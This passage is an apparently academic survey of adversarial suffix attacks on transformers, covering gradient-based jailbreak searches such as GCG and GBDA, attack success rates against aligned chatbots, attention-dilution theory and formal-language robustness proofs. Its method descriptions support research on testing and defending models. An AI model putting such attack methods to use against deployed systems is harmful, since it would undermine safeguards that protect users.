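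Here θ is the score of token v at position i, g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At each position, the model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by P. The noise keeps the search from settling on one token too early, and a lower temperature brings the average closer to a single token's embedding. Without noise, scores of 1 for `(` and 0 for `)` give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the weight of `(` is above 0.9999.

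The improvement can be lost when a blend is converted back to a single token. In the toy example, a blend with 35% of `(` lowered the loss to 2.79. Rounding it to `)`, its larger part, returns the loss to 3.00, and rounding it to `(` raises the loss to 3.51. Lowering the temperature during the search is meant to prevent this. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) lowers it only from 1.0 to 0.9, so its blends come close to a single token only where the scores are far apart. At the end of the search, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

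Zou and colleagues compared GCG with GBDA and with PEZ, another gradient-based method, on 100 target strings that the model had to produce exactly:

| Method | ASR on Vicuna-7B | ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |

The result fits the idea that gains disappear on conversion, but the comparison did not isolate that cause. Relaxations can still work when the goal is easier. Soor and colleagues found suffixes of four to ten tokens that lowered the accuracy of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on several classification tasks. They counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas Zou and colleagues' test required one particular string.

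### Three search spaces

Whether an attack converts its vectors back into tokens is part of the threat model. Suppose an attacker appends ten positions to a balanced Dyck-1 string:

| Search space | What the attacker may append | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | Any ten vectors of the embedding's length | Infinite |
| Any tokens | Any ten brackets | 1,024 |
| Tokens inside the grammar | Ten brackets that keep the string balanced | 42 |

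Each space contains the next. The 42 balanced suffixes are among the 1,024, and every bracket has an embedding, which is one of the free vectors. The lowest loss that an attacker can reach therefore never falls as the space shrinks:

$$\min_{\text{vectors}} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{tokens}} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{grammar}} L$$

An attack that succeeds with a balanced suffix therefore also succeeds in the two larger spaces. Success with free vectors doesn't show that any token can cause the failure, but if no free vector can cause it, no token can.

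The spaces also correspond to different attackers. Anyone who can type can insert tokens, but inserting free vectors, as some researchers do in embedding-space attacks on grammar-trained models, requires being able to run the model's code. The grammatical space is the strictest test because malformed input cannot explain a failure. A recogniser can fail there only by rejecting a balanced string.

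*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scheme with two spaces between tokens and free vectors. The first contains blends whose weights are positive and add up to 1, as in GBDA, and the second contains combinations with any weights.

Experiments suggest that attacks on vectors can succeed far more often than attacks on tokens. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tried to make models produce chosen offensive words. With 30 tokens under the attacker's control, the best text attack worked on Vicuna 8% of the time. The same study attacked four models that accept images, which an encoder turns into vectors and passes to the language model alongside the text. Altering the image worked every time on all four. The comparison isn't exact, because these were not the same models as the text-only ones.

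Defences may not carry over from embedding space to discrete text either. HotFlip fooled the news classifier on 98% of articles. When Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained the classifier with small disturbances added to its character embeddings, the rate fell only to 87%. Retraining it on real character flips lowered the rate to 69%.

### Trying every suffix

When a search finds no adversarial suffix, either the model is robust or the search was too weak. With a small alphabet, testing every short suffix can show which. For example, there are only 1,024 binary suffixes of length ten, and a computer can test them all in moments. If none causes an error, the model is robust to every ten-symbol suffix on that starting string. If at least one does, any search that found no such suffix was too weak.

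GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion suffixes of two tokens and about 10⁹⁴ of 20 tokens. No computer can try every 20-token suffix, so a failed search at that length could mean either that no suffix works or that the search missed one that does.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* got round the problem by working backwards. It ran GPT-2 on huge numbers of random token sequences and noted rare outputs that some sequence had produced. Each became a test case with a known solution, and the attacks had to find that solution or another:

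| Method | Same number of tokens as the known solution | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

ARCA, which also searches by swapping tokens, was the stronger of the two attacks but still missed nearly nine in ten solutions. These attacks had also done badly against aligned chatbots, and the test showed that those failures were not evidence that the chatbots were robust. The paper appeared in June 2023, a month before GCG.

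Baker and colleagues later ran a similar check of GCG on an alphabet of two symbols. They trained an eight-layer transformer on binary strings in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol. They then treated 0 as `(` and 1 as `)` and searched for the six-symbol prompt most likely to make the model continue with a balanced string of four brackets, either `()()` or `(())`. The search problem is the same as in an attack, although a balanced continuation is not an error.

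Trying all 64 prompts showed that the best one gives a balanced continuation 59% of the time. GCG's prompts averaged 29% over ten random starts, with a mean rank of 12.3 out of 64. With two symbols, GCG uses the gradient only to choose which positions to try flipping, and it stops when no proposed flip helps. It could test up to 72 prompts in its 12 rounds, more than an exhaustive search requires.

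GCG's weakness depends on the model and the length of the prompt. On a simpler model that only had to track how often each symbol occurs, GCG came within 0.0001 of the best possible score. With six-symbol prompts, the strongest version of the researchers' own method, which searches without gradients from the transformer, found the best prompt from every starting point. But with 50 symbols, GCG did better, reaching 61% while every version of the new method stayed near 2%. There are about 10¹⁵ prompts of that length, too many to check, so nobody knows how far above 61% the best one scores.

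### Why a success rate is a lower bound

An attack can miss failures that exist, but it can't succeed where there are none. Over the same starting strings and permitted changes,

$$\text{measured ASR} \;\le\; \Pr_x\big[\,\text{some permitted } x' \text{ makes the model fail}\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the model's true vulnerability, which is 1 minus its worst-case accuracy. A stronger search can raise the left-hand side towards this value, and an exhaustive search makes the two sides equal.

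*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) compared HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, with exhaustive search on text classifiers whose permitted changes were few enough to enumerate. One classifier's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 68.1% under HotFlip and to 55.1% under exhaustive search, so HotFlip produced less than half of the possible drop. On another classifier, accuracy was 86.4% under both tests. The HotFlip result alone therefore doesn't show whether exhaustive search would lower accuracy further, or by how much.

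The inequality also assumes that every counted success is real. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, judged the same kind of attack in two ways. One counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the other asked the language model GPT-4o whether the reply was harmful:

| Model | Parameters | ASR by refusal phrases | ASR by GPT-4o |
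|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | Not usable | 4.0% |

If GPT-4o's verdicts are closer to the truth, 93.3% is not a lower bound, because it includes harmless replies. Using a membership oracle as the judge rules out this kind of error.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, probably because their loss surfaces are harder to search. A model whose loss surface is hard to search may still fail on some inputs. They also tested only 20,000 suffixes per attack, in 200 rounds of 100, which is less than a tenth of the 256,000 that the original settings allow. The three models come from different developers and were trained differently, so size may not be the only cause of the decline. The 4.0% success rate shows that GCG can break a model of 20 billion parameters, but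 it doesn't show that such a model is safe 96% of the time.

According to *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working largely on their own wrote search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, including GCG. Any ASR measured with those earlier methods may therefore understate the model's vulnerability. When there are too many suffixes to try them all, only a mathematical proof about the model can give an upper bound on its vulnerability.

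## What can be proved about the effect of added tokens

In a transformer, added tokens can influence other positions only through attention, so proofs about suffixes start from the softmax formula.

### How much attention added tokens can take

Suppose a string has n tokens with an attention score of 0, and an attacker adds k tokens with a score of m. Each original token contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax denominator and each added token contributes eᵐ, so the added tokens together take this share of the attention:

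$$\frac{k e^m}{n + k e^m}$$

With n = 100, k = 1 and m = 5, the share is 148.4/248.4, or about 60%. With m = 0 it is 1/101, or about 1%. Here is the share of a single added token for longer strings and higher scores:

| Original tokens | m = 0 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 59.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 68.8% |

The values fall down each column because of attention dilution. To keep half of the attention when there are n other tokens, a single token needs a score of ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. If the model's weights cap the score at 5, the attacker needs 68 tokens to take half of the attention from 10,000 others.

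An attacker can also cause dilution by adding tokens that draw attention away from one that the model needs. The attention suppression theorem for logical rules relies on this effect, and dilution is one suspected cause of the flip-flop errors in the next section.

The problem arises even in a very simple language, FIRST, which contains every bit string that begins with 1. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, analyse a one-layer recogniser that gives the first bit an attention score of c and every other token, including a marker placed before the string, a score of 0. A 1 has the value +½, and a 0 or the marker has the value −½. The recogniser accepts if the weighted average of these values is positive.

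With c = 5, the first bit counts as much as 148.4 other tokens. The recogniser correctly accepts a 1 followed by 147 zeros, but one more zero makes it reject. In general, it classifies every string of N bits correctly only if c > ln N.

Chiang and Cholak saw similar behaviour in trained models. They trained transformers on FIRST with strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits. The models trained on 10 bits did barely better than guessing, and the shorter the training strings, the less attention the first bit received. Multiplying all attention scores by ln n fixed this at every training length. When a translation model trained only on short sentences was tested on long ones, the same scaling raised its BLEU score slightly, from 11.4 to 12.4.

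But the same scaling helps an attacker. An added token whose original score is 1 now has a weight of e^(ln n) = n, so it takes half of the attention however long the string is.

### Hahn's two limits

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved general results about both dominance and dilution.

The result about dominance concerns hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Softmax attention approaches this as the gaps between scores grow. For every hard-attention transformer and every sufficiently long string length, there is a way to fix at most 10% of the symbols so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length. The same holds for any other percentage above 0, with c depending on the percentage.

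The proof removes one layer at a time. It fixes a few input symbols that get high attention scores from many heads, so those heads never attend to symbols that cannot score as high. Each first-layer vector then depends on only a few symbols, so the proof can treat the first layer as part of the input and repeat the argument on the next layer.

This guarantees errors on parity. Once the string is long enough, some unfixed bit has no effect on the model's output. Flipping that bit reverses the parity, so the model is wrong on exactly half of the ways to fill in the unfixed bits.

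Hahn also applies the theorem to Dyck-1, by first setting the opening fifth of the string to `(` and the closing fifth to `)`. The brackets in between still determine whether the string is balanced, but the model's output depends on almost none of them. Hard-attention transformers can recognise some other languages, such as 1*, the strings with no zeros. One head can look for a 0, and a single 0 is enough to rule the string out.

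The theorem does not provide a practical attack. The fixed symbols may lie anywhere in the string, so an attacker who can only append a suffix may be unable to place them. Hahn also proves that suitable symbols exist, by showing that a random choice has some chance of working, but does not give a way to find them.

The constant c is enormous. Removing a layer replaces c with c(2ᶜkH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that must be large for the proof to work. Even with one head and k as small as 10, c goes from 1 to 21 after one layer is removed and to about 440 million after two.

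Hahn's result about dilution covers ordinary softmax attention. Changing one symbol, other than the last, changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The reason is easiest to see in a single layer. If every score lies between −B and B, no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{B}}{n e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

For B = 2.5 this bound is 148/n, which sets no limit for 100 tokens but is about 1.5% for 10,000. Adding layers changes the constant, but the bound is still proportional to 1/n.

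An attacker with a fixed number of edits can barely change the output on a long string. On parity, this is a failure rather than a form of robustness, because every edit should reverse the output. Hahn shows that as strings get longer, a next-token predictor's loss on parity approaches the loss from guessing. On Dyck-2, when the type of the next closing bracket depends on a symbol far back in the string, the predictor's accuracy in choosing between `)` and `]` also falls to chance in the limit.

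This limits a model's confidence rather than its accuracy. A recogniser that gives valid strings a probability of 0.5001 and invalid ones 0.4999 still classifies every string correctly. Hahn notes that proving similar limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### Ways round the limits

Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer softmax transformer that recognises parity at every length. It counts the 1s, attends to the position with that number, and checks whether the position is odd or even. For `1101`, which has three 1s, it attends to position 3, which is odd, and accepts.

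The recogniser becomes less confident as the input gets longer, as Hahn's result requires. When the number of tokens n is even, the output score before the final sigmoid is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant in the weights. With c = 1 and n = 100, the recogniser gives a valid string a probability of about 0.50004.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can make this tiny signal as large as desired, but only if the constant ε in its denominator is zero. Real implementations use a positive ε for numerical stability, so Hahn's limit applies to them.

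The original construction also needed position embeddings that depend on the length of the whole string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removed that requirement with three layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gave a four-layer version that uses ordinary softmax and no layer normalisation. It also works with causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in chatbots.

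*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can recognise brackets nested at most D deep.

Suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Chiang and Cholak tried many settings and could not train a transformer to recognise parity. In their hand-built solution, the loss swung up and down rapidly with small changes to the one weight that computes the share of 1s, which would make the solution very hard for gradient descent to find.

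### Functions that depend on every symbol

Average sensitivity explains much of this difficulty. It is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all strings of a given length:

| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| First bit | 1 |
| Majority (are there more 1s than 0s?) | 8.0 |
| Parity | 101 |

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of any function of n bits computed by a one-layer transformer grows at most as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors. In one layer, each bit adds one of two fixed numbers to the numerator of the softmax average and one of two to the denominator. Each head's output is therefore a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits, and the final answer depends on a fixed number of such expressions. A known theorem limits the sensitivity of such functions.

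The sensitivity of parity is n, so no one-layer transformer can compute it at all lengths. The error rate follows too. If a model's average sensitivity is a, it gives the same answer to both strings in a share 1 − a/n of the pairs that differ in one bit. Parity requires different answers, so one string in each such pair is wrong, and

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a}{n}\right)$$

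A model as sensitive as the majority function would be wrong about the parity of at least 46% of 101-bit strings. The lower bound on a one-layer transformer's error rate approaches 50% as strings get longer.

Extra heads can help, but only if their number grows with the string's length. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows that h heads followed by a ratio of polynomials of degree at most p can compute the parity of n bits only if hp ≥ n/4, so 100 bits need at least 25 heads if p = 1. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that, in the single-layer models it studies, k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

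Transformers with more layers can compute sensitive functions, but the solutions are fragile. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study the effect of adding a tiny random disturbance to a model's weights. For long strings and sufficiently wide models with outputs of −1 and 1, the average squared change in the output is at least about a/n, where a is the function's average sensitivity and n is the string length. This bound is close to 1 for parity and close to 0 for the first bit. A transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore sits in a very narrow minimum of the loss, where almost any small change to its weights ruins the answers.

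Hahn and Rofin trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the loss minimum became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was far less sharp and hardly changed with length. They also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions. When the trained models predicted labels for the remaining strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

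A model that is less sensitive than the language will tend to miss edits that change whether a string belongs to it, which is consistent with the errors on near misses in MLRegTest. Hahn and Rofin's theorems do not predict how often a particular model will fail, because they apply to very long strings and models without causal masking, and describe the shape of the loss rather than the path of training.

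Letting the model write down intermediate steps removes the problem. For `1101`, it can write the running parity after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous one and the current bit, so the sensitivity of a single step does not grow with the string's length. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, the dip stayed shallow even at lengths around 300.

### Training can favour a single token

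Hahn's dilution result holds for fixed weights. Attention scores can grow during training, and the constant in the bound depends exponentially on them, so one token can come to dominate the attention at any given length.

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, prove in a paper of March 2026 that gradient training pushes softmax in this direction even when the task doesn't require it. They study a simplified attention head with a learned score and a learned value vector for each token. Let sᵢ be token i's share of attention, uᵢ the support its value gives to the correct answer, and ū the average support, weighted by attention. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

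$$\text{rate of change of score } i \;\propto\; s_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

Suppose three tokens each have a third of the attention and supports of 3, 2 and 1. The average support is 2, so the first token's score rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls. Each token's support also grows in proportion to its attention, which widens the first token's lead in support. With the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, the attention on the first token tends to 100%. The loss tends to zero, but it could also have done so with attention spread evenly.

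The concentration is slow, since the proof's bound improves only with the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss it is only partial, because the gradients vanish too soon. The concentration didn't appear when Varre and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, so that raising one token's weight no longer lowers the others'. The proof assumes that the gradient always points along one fixed direction, which may not be true in a real transformer.

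To test the consequences for attacks, Varre and colleagues divided a vocabulary into several separate sets. Each input contained tokens from only one set, and the model had to name the set. Any token was enough to identify it, so the model had no need to prefer one position. They then changed a single token to try to reverse the prediction.

In a model with one layer and one head, softmax attention made these flips easy. The effect gradually disappeared as heads and layers were added, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. A one-layer, one-head result is therefore a poor guide to larger models. The changed string also has no true label in the strict sense, since it mixes two sets. Calling the flip an error assumes that all the remaining tokens should outweigh the new one.

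The concentration itself appears in large language models. Varre and colleagues compared two matched 7-billion-parameter models and found that the softmax model's heads gave a considerably larger share of attention to their top token than the sigmoid model's heads did.

### Proving that a string overwhelms a model

General theorems do not determine what a particular trained model will do. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) provides an algorithm that uses the model's actual weights. A string s overwhelms a model if, for a fixed final token q, the next token after s + t + q is the same for every string t of up to a given length. The definition fixes q because the final token strongly affects the output.

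The algorithm takes the model, s, q and the total length of the input. It returns either "Overwhelmed", in which case it has produced a proof, or "Inconclusive". It has two main steps:

1. Compute an upper limit W on the worst-case deviation, which is the most that any token's output score can differ between two choices of t.
2. Run the model on one choice of t and measure the gap between the highest output score and the second highest.

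If W is less than half the gap between the two highest scores, s overwhelms the model. Suppose those scores are 6.0 and 4.0. With W = 0.9, the leading token's score stays at or above 5.1 and every other token's score stays at or below 4.9, so the output never changes. With W = 1.2, the two ranges overlap and the result is "Inconclusive", even if no choice of t changes the output.

The hardest part is finding W, and it starts from the same softmax share as before. The algorithm computes the lowest scores that the fixed tokens could have and the highest scores that the free tokens could have. If 500 fixed tokens each score at least 3 and 20 free tokens each score at most 1, the free tokens get at most

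$$\frac{20e^{1}}{500e^{3} + 20e^{1}} \approx 0.5\%$$

of the attention. The algorithm then works out how far that share could move the output, allowing for layer normalisation and the feed-forward layer.

Time and memory grow roughly as n_fix² + n_free³, where n_fix and n_free are the numbers of fixed and free tokens. The number of runs needed to test every t directly grows exponentially with n_free.

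Whether such a proof reveals errors or establishes robustness depends on the language. If s overwhelms a parity recogniser, the recogniser is wrong on half of the free strings of any given length. But in the language that forbids `000`, if s contains `000`, no suffix can make the string valid, so a correct recogniser *should* ignore t. If the recogniser's fixed answer is to reject, the same proof certifies that it answers correctly for every suffix up to the given length.

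Stambler and colleagues tested a one-layer model trained on news articles. They ran only a narrower version of the algorithm, in which t may be any reordering of one fixed passage, such as a quotation from *Hamlet*. All reorderings have the same layer-normalisation statistics, which makes W much smaller. The fixed strings were up to 500 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, news sentences or the phrase "what is it" repeated many times.

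The algorithm found overwhelming strings. W stayed almost flat up to about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply there and again at around 350. The proof sometimes continued to hold as the model generated more tokens and sometimes failed after a few.

Ignoring order would be harmless for parity, since rearranging bits does not change the number of 1s, but it would be a serious error for brackets, because `()` is balanced and `)(` is not.

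The method doesn't yet extend well to deeper models, because each additional layer multiplies the possible deviation. Stambler and colleagues say the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. For models of the size used in practice, the algorithm would nearly always return "Inconclusive".

### Limits on the outputs a prompt can force

The number of possible prompts also limits how many different outputs an attacker can force from a next-token predictor. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt produces one output, so prompts of m ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of size V can force at most Vᵐ outputs. For example, prompts of ten Dyck-1 brackets can force at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different continuations, whatever the model.

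An attacker who can insert free vectors has infinitely many prompts, but a computer cannot tell all of them apart. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, call an output accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it. They assume that the vectors have d entries and lie within a radius r, and that the model cannot distinguish values in the same cell of a grid with spacing ε. The number of outputs that m vectors can force is then at most

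$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

In a toy model with d = 4, r = 1 and ε = 0.25, a single prompt vector can force at most 9⁴ = 6,561 outputs. There are 8,192 bit strings of length 13, so at least 1,631 of them cannot be forced. At length 20, at least about 99.4% of the strings cannot be forced.

Every output could be accessible only up to a length proportional to m. Beyond that length, the accessible share shrinks exponentially. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) earlier proved a similar exponential decline for sets of outputs that a single tuned prompt must produce from different inputs.

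To test how tight the limit is, Meyer and colleagues froze several language models and optimised one to five prompt vectors to make each model reproduce a given text exactly. Success stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell quickly. That length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. The basic formula allowed lengths about 8 to 20 times greater than those observed. Better estimates of how the models use their vector space reduced the factor to about 5 to 11. Some of the remaining gap may come from searches that missed a working prompt.

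Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of accessible outputs stays finite when the prompt can have any length, but this requires a stronger assumption about precision.

These limits give little protection against typical attacks. They rule out forcing most long, exact outputs, but an attacker often needs only one wrong bracket or a short opening phrase. They also apply equally to harmless and forbidden outputs, so the few outputs an attacker can force could still include the one they want.

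### Why exact verification is hard

No program can decide, for every transformer recogniser and every language, whether an adversarial string exists. This follows from *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024), which shows that no program can decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one string. That question is the special case in which the language is empty, so every string that the recogniser accepts is an error.

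| Transformers considered | Does it accept any string? |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, strings of any length | Undecidable: no program can always answer correctly |
| Hard attention, strings of length at most n | Decidable, but NP-hard or worse |
| Fixed number of bits per value, repeating position embeddings | Decidable in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits per value, more general position embeddings | NEXPTIME-hard |

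NP-hard problems have no known efficient general solution. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a program can check a guessed solution in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no efficient general solution.

The proof of undecidability uses tiling puzzles. Given a set of tiles and rules about which may sit next to each other, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that accepts a string only if it describes a valid tiling with the required first and last tiles. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any string therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and no program can do this for all such puzzles. The problem remains undecidable even if the transformer's precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the string length.

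These results concern the worst transformer in each class, so a particular trained model may still be easy to verify, especially if it is small and the strings are short. The theorems also don't rule out methods that sometimes return no verdict, such as the overwhelming algorithm, which can answer "Inconclusive".

### Bounds for typical inputs

A proof about every input may fail simply because the model is wrong on some inputs. Training rewards good performance on the training distribution, so a small model may learn a method that depends on a property that nearly all random inputs have. For example, if each training string is 100 fair coin tosses, the model may rely on there being between 35 and 65 ones. Only about 0.18% of strings fall outside this range, so training on random samples does little to make the model handle them correctly.

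In such a case one can look for a set of typical inputs on which the model is provably right, and then prove that inputs outside the set are rare. The one-layer recogniser for FIRST shows how this works. With c = 5 and strings of 1,000 bits, it can fail only if the number of 1s among the other 999 bits is at least 73.7 away from the average of 499.5. For random bits, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a deviation this large in the harmful direction:

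$$\Pr[\text{error}] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2 \times 73.7^2}{999}\right) \approx 0.00002$$

The recogniser is therefore at least 99.998% accurate on random strings of this length. But its worst-case accuracy is zero if the attacker can choose every bit after the first, because 999 zeros make it reject a string that begins with 1, and 999 ones make it accept a string that begins with 0.

Similar calculations are possible for other one-layer attention models without layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, though they work best on long strings. The softmax denominator is the same for every possible answer, so it does not affect which answer scores highest. The model then makes an error only if a sum over the positions crosses a threshold, and if the tokens are independent, such sums are rarely far from their average.

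A bound of this kind can also cover a limited attacker. Suppose the attacker starts from a random string of 1,000 bits and may make five substitutions. Each substitution changes the number of 1s by at most one, so the attack can succeed only if the original count was at least 68.7 from the average. By the same inequality, that happens for at most 0.016% of strings, so the recogniser's worst-case accuracy against this attacker is at least 99.98%. With about 75 substitutions, the attacker can break a typical string, and the bound no longer guarantees robustness.

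## Learned shortcuts and the strings that expose them

A model can pass every ordinary test by using a shortcut, a method that differs from the language's rule. Anyone who knows the shortcut can often write a string by hand that makes it fail. Researchers have studied shortcuts in models that remember a single bit, balance brackets or give directions in Manhattan.

### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers on a language of memory instructions, named after the electronic circuit that stores one bit. The instructions are `w` (write), `i` (ignore) and `r` (read), and a bit follows each one. A write stores its bit and an ignore leaves the memory unchanged. The bit after a read must equal the stored bit. Every string begins with a write and ends with a read, as in `w1i0w0i1r0`:

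| Instruction and bit | `w1` | `i0` | `w0` | `i1` | `r0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit afterwards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The string is valid because the latest write stored a 0. Ending it with `r1` would make it invalid.

The training strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. Apart from the fixed first and last instructions, each was an ignore with probability 0.8, a write with probability 0.1 or a read with probability 0.1. The models had to predict the bit after each read. Liu and colleagues then tested them on strings with different shares of ignores:

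| Test strings | Share of ignores | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

Any of these strings could have appeared in training, but many were extremely unlikely to. A typical sparse string has two or three writes after the first. Only about 1 in 100 million ordinary strings has three or fewer, and each model trained on 160,000 strings.

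The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters, and the others ranged from 46,000 to 101 million parameters. Nearly all made no errors on the ordinary test strings, but most made occasional errors on sparse and dense strings. These error rates varied widely between training runs and even between stages of the same run. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

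Liu and colleagues found these errors by changing the instruction probabilities and sampling strings at random from the resulting distributions. They did not search for strings that would make a particular model fail. The error rates are therefore averages over those distributions, and an attacker who optimised the strings could cause higher ones.

### Two possible causes

Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve the task if its weights are right. They propose two reasons trained models still fail.

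One possible explanation is attention dilution, though extra ignore instructions need not do any harm. If their value vectors are zero, the attention average still depends only on the writes, and layer normalisation can restore its size. Earlier writes are harder to cancel, because each was once the latest write and so needs a nonzero value vector. Dilution therefore explains errors on strings with many writes more convincingly than errors on strings with many ignores.

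Suppose a model gives the latest write an attention score 3 higher than every other write, so that it counts as much as e³ ≈ 20.1 of them. The model outputs whichever bit has the greater total weight. At the end of an ordinary string with 26 writes, it is wrong only if at least 23 of the 25 earlier writes stored the opposite bit, which happens about once in 100,000 strings. At the end of a dense string with 115 writes, it is wrong about 2.5% of the time. A test on 1,000 ordinary strings would probably miss this shortcut, but an attacker can make the model output 0 instead of the correct 1 by repeating `w0` 21 times and then adding `w1r`.

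The other proposed cause is that attention can concentrate on the wrong token. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer model that encodes each position as a number. The attention score of position j for position i then includes a term c × i × j, where c depends on the weights. They prove that the model can be right at every length only if c is exactly zero. A recent ignore eventually outscores an old write if c is positive, and an old write eventually outscores a recent write if c is negative.

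A small positive c is useful on short strings because it favours later writes over earlier ones. Suppose c is 0.00001 and every write has a bonus of 5. If the only write is at position 1, the newest token's positional advantage over it is 2.6 at position 512, so the write still scores higher. From position 708 onwards the newest token scores higher, even if it is an ignore. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drift in a one-layer model trained on a simplified version of the task with 500 symbols. On a string of 834 symbols with two writes, early positions attended to the latest write, but the last positions attended almost entirely to recent, uninformative tokens.

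Later theory also suggests that finding the latest write is the hard part. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), fixed-precision softmax attention cannot find it in general. This is consistent with the hand-built solution, whose weights grow with string length. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers with a different position encoding can solve the task on strings up to length n with an error rate below 1/n¹⁰⁰, if the precision grows with log n. As with parity, training may still fail to find such weights.

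### Attempts to remove the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all, many of them to test possible fixes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train on a mixture that includes sparse and dense strings | Far fewer errors, and none detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| More ordinary data or more training steps | Fewer errors on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Larger or smaller network | No consistent trend |
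| Randomly drop half of the embedding entries in training | About 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings |
| Penalise spread-out attention | About ten times fewer errors |
| Fixed instead of learned position embeddings | Fewer errors on dense strings, no clear gain on sparse ones |

Penalising spread-out attention made it sharper, but some models then focused on the wrong write, so dilution was not the only cause of the errors. Training on the rare strings worked best by a wide margin. Even so, a model that makes no errors in about 350,000 reads could still have a true error rate of up to about 1 in 100,000 on that distribution.

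Since then, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, have compared nine designs on the same task, using four-layer models. All nine scored 100% on ordinary strings. Here are the results for six of them on the other two sets, averaged over four runs:

| Position encoding or attention design | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Learned position embeddings | 27.4% | 90.6% |
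| Relative position encoding | 41.2% | 70.5% |
| Rotary position encoding | 100% | 72.8% |
| Contextual position encoding | 100% | 95.1% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 100% |

These figures count a string as correct only if every answer is correct. A dense string has about 115 reads, so an error rate of 1.1% per read would lower the score to about 27% if errors were independent. The models with no position encoding and those with rotary encoding both scored perfectly on ordinary strings but had opposite weaknesses.

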